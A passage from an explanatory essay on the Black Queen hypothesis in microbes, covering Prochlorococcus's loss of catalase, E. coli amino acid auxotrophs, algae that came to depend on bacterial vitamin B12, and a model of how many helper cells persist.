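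The model treats all cells of a species as identical and unchanging, which McCullough and colleagues list as a limitation. At a constant peroxide level, a population in the model either grows or shrinks and cannot do one after the other. But in the *Prochlorococcus* cultures that Calfee and colleagues dosed with 0.35 µM peroxide, the 1% of cells that survived were growing again by day six, although they had not removed the peroxide. Some cells may have been hardier from the start, or the survivors may have adjusted. A concentration that kills most of a population may therefore not eliminate it.

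### Rising carbon dioxide

Helpers can also become less effective without becoming rarer. In *The impact of elevated CO2 on Prochlorococcus and microbial interactions* (2017), Hennon, Morris and colleagues grew *Prochlorococcus* and EZ55 together at 400 parts per million of carbon dioxide, roughly today's level, and at 800, a level projected for 2100. At the higher level, EZ55 used its catalase gene less, and the cultures removed peroxide at about one-sixth the rate.

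By the formula above, removal six times slower would raise peroxide from 0.1 to 0.6 µM, a concentration that killed 99% of *Prochlorococcus* in 12 hours in Calfee and colleagues' experiments. Peroxide would rise this much only if every helper in the ocean responded as EZ55 did, and there is no good reason to assume so. *Community context and pCO2 impact the transcriptome of the "helper" bacterium Alteromonas* again found that carbon dioxide affected EZ55 more than *Prochlorococcus* or *Synechococcus*, but it tested the same helper strain. Lu and colleagues also tested EZ55 that had evolved alongside *Prochlorococcus* for 500 generations at 800 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The material it released could still break down peroxide, so it had not lost that ability.

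### How *Prochlorococcus* lost the gene

Most *Synechococcus* genomes sequenced by 2012 contained *katG*, unlike those of *Prochlorococcus*. Morris and colleagues compared a family tree of the gene with a family tree of the organisms. All the marine *Synechococcus* versions of *katG* are on one branch of the gene tree, which suggests they come from a single ancestral copy. The simplest explanation is that the common ancestor of *Synechococcus* and *Prochlorococcus* had the gene, and that several lineages later lost it, including all of *Prochlorococcus*.

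The two trees don't match everywhere, though, because *katG* has often moved between distantly related species. The common ancestor of *Prochlorococcus* and *Synechococcus* might therefore have already lost the gene, and *Synechococcus* might have regained it after the split. The 2011 paper left open whether the loss came before or after the split. Most cyanobacteria have *katG*, so the line leading to *Prochlorococcus* almost certainly lost it at some point. But a loss before the split would have little to do with how *Prochlorococcus* lives.

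Morris and colleagues also point out that *Prochlorococcus* often picks up genes from other cells, yet none of the sequenced strains had regained *katG*. They infer that the gene would bring no net benefit. This is reasonable evidence that the gene wouldn't help today, but it can't show why the ancestor lost it. *A timeline of bacterial and archaeal diversification in the ocean* dates the origin of *Prochlorococcus* to about 230 million years ago, and nobody knows which microbes were removing peroxide then.

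The 0.2% saving in iron is one possible reason for the loss, and chance is another. The 2011 paper suggests a third, that catalase could do more harm than good near the surface. In human skin cells, the enzyme produces another harmful form of oxygen under ultraviolet light, and bacterial catalase might do the same.

A fourth possibility is that *katG* disappeared in a general shrinking of the genome. *Strong Genome-Wide Selection Early in the Evolution of Prochlorococcus* reconstructed 1,269 ancestral genes of known functional type and found that *Prochlorococcus* lost 259 of them early on, with no sign that the losses suited it to a particular way of life. But *katG* probably disappeared before most of the shrinking, unless separate branches lost it independently. The strain MIT9313 belongs to the earliest branch of *Prochlorococcus* and has kept a fairly large genome, yet it lacks *katG*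 too.

Such an early loss makes it more plausible that neighbours played no part in it. In 2005, *Accelerated evolution associated with genome reduction in a free-living prokaryote* argued that the first *Prochlorococcus* lived in deep, dimly lit water. Little peroxide forms there, so *katG* would have been nearly useless and could have decayed. Descendants would later have moved up to the surface, where other microbes were already keeping peroxide low. They would depend on those microbes just as much as they do now, even though the microbes had not caused the gene loss.

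More recent work makes the deep origin less certain. *Novel isolates expand the physiological diversity of Prochlorococcus and illuminate its macroevolution* describes reconstructions in which the ancestor lived throughout the sunlit zone. In that account, newer lineages used up the nutrients near the surface and displaced the older ones into deeper water. If so, MIT9313 lives deep because of later competition, and its ancestors encountered peroxide near the surface.

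MIT9313 also provides evidence against the deep-water explanation, because it can grow at 0.8 µM of peroxide, which kills the types that live in the mixed layer. It does so without *katG*, perhaps because it has a protein that binds iron or a thicker cell wall. The lineages that encounter the most peroxide therefore have the weakest defences. This would be strange if each lineage had to protect itself, but it makes sense if neighbours were protecting them. Morris, Johnson and colleagues reach the same conclusion. This pattern is a better argument for the Black Queen hypothesis than the missing *katG*, because these defences seem to have disappeared around the time *Prochlorococcus* moved into the brightest water.

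The weak point in this argument is the timing of the loss. Another deep-water type, eSS120, branches off between MIT9313 and the surface types, and the 2011 experiments did not include it. If eSS120 is as sensitive to peroxide as the surface types, their shared ancestor probably lost its resistance while it still lived in deep water, and the deep-water explanation would apply to this loss too. If eSS120 tolerates peroxide as MIT9313 does, the loss more likely came with the move to the surface, where it was safe only because of the helpers.

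## Bacteria that stop making amino acids

*Escherichia coli* normally makes all 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. *Prochlorococcus* lost its catalase before anyone could observe it, but an experiment on *E. coli* can cover thousands of generations, so researchers can watch the bacteria lose the ability to make amino acids. They can also delete a gene and measure how the loss affects the cell's fitness.

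The experiments consistently show that a bacterium benefits from losing an amino acid pathway when the medium supplies the amino acid. Results differ on whether enough leaks from neighbouring cells to give the same benefit, and this question matters more for the Black Queen hypothesis.

### Measuring what a lost pathway is worth

To make an auxotroph, researchers can replace a gene in the amino acid's pathway with an antibiotic resistance gene. Only cells in which the swap worked survive the antibiotic. The researchers then cut out the resistance gene and check that the strain cannot grow unless they add the amino acid.

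Researchers measure an auxotroph's fitness by growing it for a day in a tube with the wild type (the unmodified strain) and counting both before and after. D'Souza and Kost told their strains apart with a marker that turns colonies red or white. Each strain's score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which it multiplied, and the auxotroph's relative fitness is its score divided by the wild type's. If the wild type multiplied 1,000-fold, its score is 6.9. An auxotroph with a relative fitness of 1.13 would then have a score of 7.8, which means it multiplied about 2,450-fold. If the two strains started in equal numbers, there would be about five auxotrophs for every two wild-type cells at the end of the day.

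The 13% advantage in *Less is more* came from direct competitions of this kind. D'Souza et al. tested 20 auxotrophs, and nearly all outgrew the wild type when the medium contained the compound they could not make. The size of the advantage depended on the compound's concentration. Deleting the same genes from another bacterium, *Acinetobacter baylyi*, affected fitness differently, so a result from *E. coli* may not apply to other species.

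In those competitions the researchers supplied the compound, but in *Fitness and stability of obligate cross-feeding interactions that emerge upon gene loss*, Pande, Merker and colleagues (2013) had bacteria supply it. They deleted two genes from each strain. One deletion left the strain unable to make one amino acid, and the other made it release a different one, so two strains could feed each other if each released what the other needed. Most of these pairs outgrew the wild type, even in direct competition, because each partner saved more by not making one amino acid than it lost by overproducing another.

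This is stronger evidence of a growth advantage, because the benefit of losing a pathway outweighed the burden of feeding a partner. The pairs show that losing a pathway can help bacteria grow when their neighbours release a lot of the product. But the researchers created the leak on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how much ordinary cells release.

### Two thousand generations

D'Souza and Kost let auxotrophs arise on their own. They grew eight populations of wild-type *E. coli* in medium with all 20 amino acids and eight in medium with none. Each day they moved about 1,000 cells from each population into fresh medium, where the cells multiplied to about a million. At roughly ten generations a day, 2,000 generations took about 200 days.

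At intervals they grew 1,000 colonies from each population on plates with amino acids and copied them onto plates without. Any colony that failed to grow on the second plate was an auxotroph. They then used 20 more kinds of plate, each missing one amino acid, to find out which ones it needed. The populations that received amino acids gave these results:

| Generation | Populations with auxotrophs | Auxotrophs' share of those populations |
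|---|---|---|
| 0, 250 and 500 | 0 of 8 | None found |
| 1,000 | 4 of 8 | 0.8–2.5% |
| 1,500 | 2 of 8 | 5.7–20% |
| 2,000 | 6 of 8 | 0.6–7.5% |

The proportion of auxotrophs fluctuated a lot. In one population, they made up 5.7% at generation 1,500 and were no longer detected by generation 2,000, though a search of 1,000 colonies can easily miss a type rarer than about one in a thousand.

By the end, the average auxotroph could no longer make ten of the amino acids, and some could not make any. This is surprising because each further loss brought a smaller gain in the 2015 experiments by D'Souza and colleagues. Mutations in regulatory genes may explain how the bacteria lost so many abilities, since one such mutation can turn down several pathways at once. D'Souza and Kost sequenced eight auxotrophs, and only one had lost genes for enzymes that make an amino acid, proline.

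Selection probably favoured at least some of these losses directly. The evolved auxotrophs were fitter than their ancestor when amino acids were available and less fit when they were not. But unrelated mutations might have explained their success, because prototrophs from the same populations were also fitter than the ancestor, with or without amino acids. To check, D'Souza and Kost put 13 of the auxotrophs' mutations into the ancestor one at a time. Seven caused auxotrophy, and four of those seven raised fitness when amino acids were available. It is less clear how the losses raised fitness. The auxotrophs may have saved resources by making less protein, but D'Souza and Kost note that they may also have broken down some of the amino acids for energy.

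More puzzlingly, the auxotrophs stayed rare. By the scoring method above, a strain with a steady 13% advantage would go from 1% to 99% of a population in about ten days, but these auxotrophs never exceeded 20% in any count over 200 days. In Koskiniemi and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, beneficial deletions took over completely in *Salmonella* populations grown in rich medium for 1,000 generations.

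Part of the reason is that the evolved auxotrophs had to compete with prototrophs that had been adapting for just as long, not with the ancestor. D'Souza and Kost also found negative frequency dependence. When they mixed auxotrophs and prototrophs from the same population at ratios of 1 to 100 and 100 to 1, whichever type was rare became more common. The auxotrophs started growing sooner than the prototrophs but also stopped sooner, probably because they used up the amino acids in the medium.

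Auxotrophs also turned up in three of the eight populations that never received amino acids. They remained rare, making up nearly 2% of one population after 500 generations and about 1% of two others after 1,500, and they typically needed only one or two amino acids. None could grow alone without added amino acids, but when D'Souza and Kost grew them with prototrophs from their own populations, they did about as well as they did alone with amino acids. Of all these results, this one comes closest to Black Queen loss, because other cells were the only possible source of the missing amino acids.

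### Single cells among wild-type neighbours

In *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities*, Ramesh, Fara and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the leak is large enough. They made *E. coli* auxotrophs for methionine, proline and tryptophan and mixed each with the wild type at a ratio of one to nine. The cells grew in chambers 40 micrometres square and less than a micrometre high, while fresh medium flowed past. The auxotrophs glowed red and the wild type green. The researchers photographed the cells under a microscope every five minutes for about 12 hours and used software to calculate each cell's growth rate.

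Without added amino acids, the auxotrophs grew at 0.23 per hour, doubling in three hours, while the wild type grew at 0.70 per hour, doubling in one. When the medium contained the missing amino acid, the auxotrophs grew about 7% faster than the wild type (0.90 versus 0.84 per hour), although for methionine and proline the difference was barely statistically significant.

For gene loss to be favoured, its benefit (B) must be larger than its cost (C). Without added amino acids, the auxotrophs grew at about a quarter of their maximum rate, so C was about 0.74. Even under the interpretation of the growth rates most favourable to gene loss, B was only about 0.22.

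An auxotroph grows more slowly as it multiplies, because its descendants stay close by and compete for the amino acid that neighbouring cells leak. Ramesh and colleagues found that when the share of other auxotrophs within five micrometres of an auxotroph rose by 10%, its growth fell by 7% to 12%, depending on the amino acid. Wild-type cells with many auxotrophs around them also grew slightly more slowly, probably because they normally take back some of the amino acids they leak. Both effects disappeared when the medium supplied the amino acid.

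### How much more would have to leak

Ramesh and colleagues used a mathematical model to estimate how much leakage an auxotroph would need. For an auxotroph surrounded entirely by wild-type cells, the growth rate relative to theirs is:

r = (1 + s) × I / (K + I)

Here s is the growth benefit of losing the pathway when the amino acid is plentiful, I is the concentration of the amino acid inside the auxotroph, and K is the concentration at which the auxotroph grows at half its maximum rate. They concluded that the auxotrophs could outgrow the wild type only if the wild type leaked about 25 times as much as it did.

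The formula shows why the gap is so large. The auxotroph keeps pace with the wild type when r is 1, which requires I to equal K/s. Ramesh and colleagues calculate s by comparing the growth rate of auxotrophs that have the amino acid (0.90) with that of wild-type cells that do not (0.70). This makes s 0.29, so the auxotroph needs a concentration of about 3.5 K. At the growth rate they observed, about a third of the wild type's, the formula gives a concentration of 0.34 K, so the concentration has to rise about tenfold. A cell that grows three times as fast also uses up the amino acid three times as fast, so the supply has to rise about 30-fold. The published figure is a little lower because it is based on an auxotroph with no other auxotrophs nearby, which grows somewhat faster.

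The result depends heavily on s, and 0.29 may be too high. The wild type also grew faster when the medium contained the amino acid, at 0.84 instead of 0.70. If neighbouring cells leaked 25 times as much, the wild type would probably speed up too, and the auxotroph's real advantage would be closer to 7%. It would then need a concentration of about 14 K, and the same calculation gives a leak roughly 100 times the one in the chambers. Ramesh and colleagues describe their leakage rates as order-of-magnitude estimates. The figure of 25 is also best treated as one, and it is more likely to be too low than too high.

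### Why the two experiments differ

In both experiments, auxotrophs outgrew the original strain when the medium supplied amino acids and lost to it when the medium did not. The results conflict for rare auxotrophs whose only source of amino acids was their neighbours. In D'Souza and Kost's tubes, such auxotrophs increased from a starting ratio of 1 to 100. In the chambers of Ramesh and colleagues, even an auxotroph with only wild-type neighbours would have fallen far behind.

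The groups used different sugars, temperatures and laboratory strains of *E. coli*, any of which could affect leakage. A more important difference may be that D'Souza and Kost's auxotrophs had evolved alongside their neighbours. Auxotrophs from the populations with added amino acids generally grew better with prototrophs from their own population than with the ancestor. Either the prototrophs had started to release more amino acids, or the auxotrophs had become better at taking them up. But evolving together can't explain everything, because auxotrophs from the populations without added amino acids grew just as well with the ancestor as with their own prototrophs.

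The flow of medium could explain much of the rest. Fresh medium probably carried some of the leaked amino acids out of the chambers, while in a closed tube they could build up all day. The bacteria in the tubes also grew and starved in a daily cycle, and starving cells may release amino acids or burst. Ramesh and colleagues kept their cells growing steadily and list the absence of starvation and bursting among the limits of their study. A count after 24 hours also includes any growth on what other cells released late in the day, whereas the microscope measurements cover only growth under steady conditions. Neither group varied the flow or the starvation separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

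Spatial structure can help or harm an auxotroph. In the chambers it did harm, because related auxotrophs crowded together. *Microbial cross-feeding stabilized by segregation of a dependent mutant from its independent ancestor* (2025) describes a case where it helped. A mutant of the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* could no longer use nitrogen gas and relied on ammonium from another species, *Rhodopseudomonas palustris*. In a uniform culture, the mutant lost to its ancestor because ammonium was scarce. It survived when it lived apart from its ancestor but could still get ammonium, even though losing the function gave it no growth advantage.

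In the chambers, the wild type both supplied the auxotroph and competed with it, so the auxotroph could not be close to its supplier without also being close to its competitor. An auxotroph that depends on a different species could establish itself more easily. The 25-fold threshold is therefore a good reason to doubt that auxotrophs can easily establish themselves by feeding on their own relatives, but a weaker reason to doubt the hypothesis for mixed communities.

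Computer simulations in *Pervasive Selection for Cooperative Cross-Feeding in Bacterial Communities* (Germerodt, Bohl and colleagues, 2016) suggest that the outcome also depends on the external supply of amino acids. Strains that had simply lost a pathway did better when amino acids were plentiful, while strains that fed each other did better when amino acids were scarce and the habitat was structured.

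### How amino acids get out of cells

Unlike hydrogen peroxide, many amino acids do not pass easily through cell membranes. Cells make and use them internally, so it is not obvious why any would be available to neighbours. In *Emergence of Metabolite Provisioning as a By-Product of Evolved Biological Functions*, Gude, Pherribo and Taga (2020) propose two main routes by which they could become available.

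One way amino acids leave cells is lysis, in which a cell bursts and spills its contents. In the ocean, viruses burst an estimated 20% to 40% of microbial biomass every day. A single burst feeds the neighbours only briefly, and the amino acids in proteins become available only if something digests the proteins. But viruses tend to attack whichever population is most abundant, so different populations crash at different times, and together they could provide a steady supply. Gude and colleagues acknowledge that there is little experimental evidence so far for such overlapping cycles.

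The other route is export through the membrane. *E. coli* has proteins that pump out cysteine, which is toxic if it builds up. Cells may also make more of some amino acids than they need, because a shortage of even one slows growth, while a small surplus may do little harm if the cell can pump it out. Adjusting each amino acid separately is also difficult. Serine, for example, is a raw material for glycine, cysteine and methionine, so a cell has to make enough for all of them. If Gude and colleagues are right, some leakage is a side effect of how a cell meets its own needs, and it would continue even if neighbours gave nothing in return.

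Leaks large enough to live on still seem uncommon. *Spontaneously established syntrophic yeast communities improve bioproduction* (2023) reports a test of 1,891 pairs of yeast auxotrophs not engineered to overproduce anything. Only 49 pairs, or 2.6%, could grow together without supplements. The test was strict because each partner had to leak what the other lacked. If leaks in the two directions were independent, a 2.6% success rate for pairs would mean that about one leak in six was large enough.

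Living with a partner doesn't necessarily lead to further losses either. In *Reciprocal cross-feeding between bacteria can limit the emergence of metabolic dependencies*, Chuang, Behringer and colleagues (2026) grew *E. coli* and *R. palustris* together and separately, and concluded that feeding each other can limit the evolution of new dependencies. They also note that researchers have documented few cases of bacteria losing genes because a partner was feeding them.

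### How common auxotrophs are in nature

Estimates of how many bacteria are auxotrophs vary widely, partly because they count different things. According to Gude and colleagues, genome studies indicate that most microbes cannot make at least one amino acid, cofactor (a helper molecule for enzymes, often derived from a vitamin) or building block of DNA. For amino acids alone, Josep Ramoneda and colleagues found in 2023 that about 20% of bacteria cannot make all they need, according to a summary by the Spanish research institute CEAB-CSIC.

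Researchers usually predict auxotrophy by searching a genome for the genes of each known pathway, but this method is disputed. If a bacterium makes an amino acid with an unidentified enzyme, the search wrongly counts it as an auxotroph. *Bacterial Amino Acid Auxotrophies Enable Energetically Costlier Proteomes* (2025) notes that earlier estimates of auxotrophy may have been too high for this reason, although many bacteria do lack some of the pathways.

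D'Souza and Kost argue that such searches make the opposite mistake and miss many auxotrophs, since most of those they sequenced still had their enzyme genes. This objection is fair for recent losses, but over longer periods mutations would damage the unused enzyme genes and make the loss detectable in the genome. The undercount is therefore probably smaller in nature than in a 200-day experiment, and Ramoneda and colleagues' 20% seems a reasonable working figure for amino acids.

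The surest test of whether a bacterium needs an amino acid is to grow it without that amino acid, but this requires a species that grows in the laboratory. *Auxotrophic interactions* (Johnson, Alexander and colleagues, 2020) lists the confirmed cases for aquatic microbes, and only two of the entries are for amino acids. SAR11, the group of ocean bacteria that includes *Pelagibacter*, needs glycine and serine, and *Pseudomonas syringae* from Antarctic fresh water needs isoleucine and valine.

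Auxotrophs are most common where amino acids are abundant, such as in the human gut and in dairy products. D'Souza and Kost also point to the amino-acid-rich mucus that fills the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis. Researchers have isolated both auxotrophic and prototrophic strains of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* from it, much like the mixtures that evolved in the tubes. This pattern suggests that many auxotrophs get their amino acids mainly from a host or its food, and less from what other bacteria leak.

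The pattern does not establish that selection favoured the losses. Ramesh and colleagues point out that an unneeded pathway can also simply decay where amino acids are always available. Chance has often seemed the likelier cause in bacteria that live inside insects, but in D'Souza and Kost's experiment selection favoured some of the losses even though only about 1,000 cells were transferred each day. They note that about the same number usually passes to each new insect host.

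## Algae that came to need vitamin B12 from bacteria

Roughly half of algal species need vitamin B12, which only bacteria and archaea can make. These algae came to need it by losing an enzyme that had let them live without it. They never had the ability to make B12, so their loss differs from that of *E. coli* auxotrophs, which lost the ability to make amino acids.

### Two enzymes for the same job

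Some algae have two enzymes that make the amino acid methionine, METH and METE. Only METH needs vitamin B12 as a cofactor, so an alga with both enzymes can grow whether or not the water contains B12. An alga that loses METE can still make methionine, but only if it can take up B12.

METH is the better enzyme when B12 is available. *Fundamental shift in vitamin B12 eco-physiology of a model alga* (Helliwell, Collins and colleagues, 2014) cites a measurement that puts its catalytic efficiency at 100 times that of METE. A cell that relies on METE therefore has to make more of the enzyme. By one estimate for a diatom, a common kind of alga, using METE takes about 30 times as much nitrogen and 42 times as much zinc as using METH.

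Comparisons of algal genomes, including one that Helliwell and colleagues published in 2011, found that the species that need B12 are those without a working METE gene. *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, a single-celled green alga, has both METE and the B12-dependent enzyme METH. Its relatives *Volvox carteri* and *Gonium pectorale* have only broken remains of the METE gene. Their ancestors must therefore have had the gene, and they probably lost it fairly recently, because mutations gradually erase an unused gene. Species that need B12 are also scattered across the algal family tree, often next to close relatives that do not. Many separate losses explain this pattern better than a single ancient one.

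The genomes can't show whether a supply of B12 caused any of these losses, so Helliwell and colleagues tried to cause such a loss in the laboratory by supplying B12.

### A loss from its first mutation

The researchers started 46 populations of *C. reinhardtii* from a single colony. Half received no B12, and half received 1,000 nanograms per litre, which is more than dependent algae need. Three times a week they moved about 8,000 cells from each population into fresh medium, where the cells went through about ten generations before the next transfer. The experiment ran for 70 transfers, or about 700 generations.

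After about 600 generations, one of the 23 populations grown with B12 grew poorly without it. On plates that lacked B12, some of its cells formed normal colonies and others formed tiny ones. Cells from the tiny colonies depended on the vitamin. None of the other populations contained such cells.

The researchers had stored samples during the experiment, so they could trace how the dependent cells took over. Dependent cells made up 1.6% of the population after 40 transfers and 99.7% after 70. The ratio of dependent to independent cells therefore rose about 20,000-fold in roughly 300 generations. For that to happen, dependent cells had to grow only about 5% faster than independent ones.

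Helliwell and colleagues then went back to the sample from transfer 50, when fewer than 30% of the cells were dependent, and repeated the next ten transfers at several concentrations of B12. The dependent cells spread again at 200 nanograms per litre and above, so they probably had not taken over by luck the first time. However, the repeat began with the mutation already present, and the mutation had appeared only once in 23 populations.

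A transposon, a piece of DNA that can move around the genome, had inserted itself into the METE gene. It was 238 DNA letters long and disabled the gene by introducing a signal that stops protein production early. The researchers detected the METE protein in the ancestor but not in a dependent clone.

### Whether losing METE caused the advantage

The population had been evolving for hundreds of generations, so some other mutation might have explained the dependent cells' success. To check, Helliwell and colleagues measured the growth of ten clones of each type in medium with B12. The dependent clones grew about 9% faster than independent clones from the same population, but the difference was not statistically significant.

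A better comparison came from revertants, cells descended from dependent clones that had lost the transposon again. Revertants should have carried almost all the same mutations as the dependent cells, apart from the one in METE. They grew significantly more slowly than the dependent clones, and at nearly the same rate as cells that had never lost METE. The test was small and nobody had sequenced the whole genomes, but it is fairly good evidence that losing METE helped.

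It is much less clear why losing METE helped. *C. reinhardtii* turns the gene down when B12 is present, so its cells were already making very little of the enzyme. An advantage of 5% or more is large for losing a gene that is nearly silent. By comparison, the estimated iron saving from losing an active catalase in *Prochlorococcus* was 0.2%. The dependent cells also still made RNA from the broken gene, so they can't have saved much on that step. Helliwell and colleagues suggest that even a little METE may burden the cell beyond the materials it contains, but they did not identify how.

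The dependent algae took over completely, whereas the amino acid auxotrophs in D'Souza and Kost's experiment stayed rare. A likely reason is that the algae received five times the vitamin B12 concentration at which dependent cells could grow unimpaired, so they did not run short as they became more common.

### The way back

This kind of transposon can cut itself out of a gene as well as insert itself into one. When the researchers put dependent cells on plates without B12, tiny colonies appeared within eight days. Three days later, darker clumps were growing inside some of them. In these clumps the transposon had cut itself out of METE completely, which restored the original gene and the cells' ability to live without B12.

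In one clone, the transposon had left nine DNA letters behind in the gene. Three letters code for one amino acid, so the gene's protein had three extra amino acids in a part that varies little between species, and it did not work. With no transposon left to remove, the clone, known as metE7 in later work, stayed dependent on B12.

A new dependence can therefore be temporary or lasting, depending on how the gene broke. Helliwell and colleagues suggest that reversible losses could help explain why closely related algal strains differ in their need for B12. Reversal can also happen without a transposon. *Development of a Biotechnology Platform for the Fast-Growing Cyanobacterium Synechococcus* describes a bacterium that needed B12 but produced mutants that could grow without it. The fastest-growing mutant had two DNA letters changed near the start of its *metE* gene, which suggests that the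 original gene was intact but not active enough. In an alga that has lost METE for good, further mutations would eventually destroy what remains of the gene.

### Living on bacteria

In the evolution experiment, the researchers supplied the B12. In nature it has to come from prokaryotes, so Helliwell and colleagues also grew the algae with three species of rhizobia, soil bacteria that can live in partnership with plant roots. They first used dependent algae that could still revert. Without added B12, no algae grew for five days. After that, algae grew in every culture, even those without bacteria. Revertants had taken over in the cultures with no source of B12 and in those with *Mesorhizobium loti*. The cultures with the other two species contained both dependent and independent algae.

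The stable clone could not escape in this way. It grew with all three bacterial species, but not without bacteria or added B12. The bacteria released enough B12 to keep a dependent alga alive, but *M. loti*, at least, did not release enough to stop independent algae from displacing it.

Bunbury, Deery and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the onset of B12‐based mutualisms using a recently evolved Chlamydomonas auxotroph*, grew metE7, its B12-independent ancestor and a revertant, each in a separate culture with *M. loti*. The medium contained no B12 and no organic carbon, so the bacteria had to live on what the algae released. All three algae grew, but from the second day the two B12-independent strains grew faster than metE7 and reached higher densities.

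Unlike the *E. coli* auxotrophs that Ramesh and colleagues studied, metE7 did not have to compete with its suppliers for B12, because *M. loti* does not take the vitamin back up. Even so, metE7 did worse than its ancestor. Losing METE seems to speed growth by 5% to 9% when B12 is plentiful, so a shortage of B12 must have slowed metE7's growth by more than that.

### How much B12 the bacteria release

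The shortage was not due to *M. loti* retaining its B12. When Bunbury and colleagues grew the bacteria alone on glycerol, the medium contained almost 1,000 nanograms of B12 per litre after six days, about a hundred times the concentration at which metE7, growing on light alone, reaches half its maximum density.

The co-cultures had too few bacteria to supply the algae with enough B12. Adding glycerol raised the number of *M. loti* about tenfold, and a day or two later the algae began to increase, eventually reaching about ten times the density in untreated cultures. Adding B12 increased the algae by about as much but did not increase the bacteria. The amount of food the algae gave the bacteria therefore limited the supply of B12. *M. loti* also made 45% less B12 with the algae than it did alone at a similar density.

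Small differences in how much B12 bacteria release can still greatly affect algal growth. Bunbury and colleagues engineered *E. coli* to make B12, then disabled part of the B12 uptake system in a second strain, which left 1.5 times as much B12 in the medium. After three days, metE7 was over 100 times denser with the second strain than with the first, and the second strain itself was 1.6 times as dense as the first. Bunbury and colleagues did not grow the independent algae with *E. coli*, so these results show only that metE7 can live on B12 from *E. coli*, not how it would compare with its ancestor.

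When the researchers mixed the two strains, the share of the one that released more B12 fell whether or not algae were present. By the ninth day, most of the mixed cultures contained no detectable algae. The strain that released more B12 also carried an antibiotic resistance gene that may have slowed its growth somewhat, so the extra B12 was not necessarily the only reason its share fell.

Researchers do not yet know how B12 leaves the bacteria. Nobody has found a bacterial pump that exports it, and it may spill out when cells die. Calatrava, Tejada-Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii, a Reference Organism to Study Algal–Microbial Interactions*, report that in some studies the bacteria had to be growing to support dependent algae, while in others burst cells were enough.

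Bunbury and colleagues' measurements don't settle the question, but they make it a little harder to believe that cell death alone releases the B12. In cultures of the three rhizobia, about half of the B12 was outside the cells after six days. If death alone had released it, and living and dead cells had contained similar amounts, about as many cells would have had to burst as remained whole. That seems like a lot for a young culture, though cells that died early may have contained more B12. The *E. coli* result also shows that the amount neighbours receive depends on how much B12 the bacteria take back as well as how much gets out.

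In 2016, Helliwell and colleagues reported that cyanobacteria use a variant of B12 called pseudocobalamin, which is far harder for algae to use. Some algae can convert it to a form they can use, but for others, nearby cyanobacteria may be a poor source of B12.

### When METE is worth keeping

This case differs from the usual Black Queen pattern because the algae never supplied B12. When an alga loses METE, the number of B12 producers stays the same, and any shortage comes from algae using up the vitamin. Algae that need B12 could even increase its supply if they feed the bacteria that make it, though in the experiments with metE7 this food was not enough to end the shortage.

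Natural waters often contain far less B12 than the 200 nanograms per litre at which dependent cells spread in the laboratory. Helliwell and colleagues cite measurements of less than 10 nanograms per litre in some fresh water, and B12 is typically undetectable in the sunlit layer of some coastal seas they mention. But a low concentration does not necessarily mean a low supply, because algae may take up B12 as fast as bacteria release it. Concentrations may also be higher close to bacteria. Wild algae may need less B12 than metE7 does, or become better at living with bacteria over time. Calatrava and colleagues describe an experiment in which the dependent *C. reinhardtii* grew better with bacteria after evolving alongside them.

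Heat probably makes METE less valuable. At high temperatures *C. reinhardtii* expresses the gene less, and without B12 the cells bleach and die. Adding the vitamin, or bacteria that make it, rescues them. So even an alga with METE can depend on bacteria in hot conditions.

An unreliable supply of B12 is a much stronger reason to keep METE. In the evolution experiment, dependent cells took about 300 generations to increase 20,000-fold relative to independent ones. If the B12 had then run out and the dependent cells had stopped growing, the independent cells could have reversed that gain by doubling 14 or 15 times, which would have taken between three and four days at the experiment's pace. Stored B12 would delay the losses a little, and a few cells might revert to independence, but an alga that often goes several days without B12 is unlikely to do better by losing METE.

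## Why some helpers remain

When an alga loses METE, the bacteria around it still make as much B12 as before. In most Black Queen losses, though, the organism that loses the function had been supplying others, so each loss leaves one fewer helper and one more cell relying on the rest. Losing the function therefore becomes less advantageous as the loss spreads, an effect called negative frequency dependence. The loss stops spreading when its benefit, B, equals the harm from the shortage, C.

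### Where the loss stops

An illustration with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that losing a function saves a cell 10% of its limiting resource, so B is 0.10, and that the mutant cannot live without the product. Suppose also that a population made up entirely of helpers leaks four times what a mutant needs for full growth. If p is the helpers' share of the population, the supply is 4p times the need, and the cost is:

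C = 1 − 4p

This holds while p is below 0.25. Above that, the mutant has all it needs and C is zero.

The first mutants live almost entirely among helpers and grow about 11% faster than the helpers do. Mutants keep this advantage until helpers make up only a quarter of the population, when the mutants begin to run short. At p = 0.225, C is 0.10 and both types grow equally fast. If the helpers' share fell to 0.20, beneficiaries would grow about 11% more slowly than helpers, and the helpers would recover.

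More generally, if an all-helper population leaks R times what a mutant needs, the loss stops spreading at p = (1 − B)/R. Halving the leakiness makes R equal to 2, so the loss stops at p = 0.45. If R is below 0.9, even a single mutant surrounded by helpers gets too little, and the loss never spreads. This was true of the *E. coli* that Ramesh and colleagues grew in chambers, because the auxotrophs needed far more than the wild type leaked.

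The size of the saving mainly affects how fast beneficiaries spread. It has little effect on how many helpers remain, which depends mainly on the leak. If B were 0.002, the estimate for catalase in *Prochlorococcus*, helpers would settle at 24.95% of the population instead of 22.5%. The example assumes a constant population size. In the formula from Morris and colleagues, supply depends on the number of helpers in a given volume, so a denser population could get the same supply from a smaller share of helpers.

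Helpers and beneficiaries can coexist in this way even in well-mixed water where they compete for the same limiting resource. Normally, the better competitor would displace the other.

### No reserve, and sometimes no helpers

Before the first loss, the imaginary population leaked four times what a mutant needed. Once helpers and beneficiaries are in balance, it leaks 0.9 times what a mutant needs. Selection removes the surplus because beneficiaries outgrow helpers while any surplus remains.

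At this balance, beneficiaries are vulnerable to a drop in supply. Suppose a change in the weather cuts each helper's leak by a third. A mutant in the original population would still have received 2.7 times what it needed. At the balance, however, the supply falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and beneficiaries, which make up more than three-quarters of the population, grow a third more slowly than helpers. They remain at a disadvantage until helpers increase to about 34% of the population, which restores the balance.

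Fewer helpers remain when other species also supply the product. If other species provide half of what a mutant needs, the species' own helpers have to provide only another 0.4, and their share falls to 10%. If other species provide more than 0.9, the loss continues however rare the helpers become, and the ancestor disappears. Morris and colleagues expect this outcome where the suppliers are unrelated organisms that do not compete with the mutant and its ancestor. They predict that losses will continue across the community until no species would gain from losing another function.

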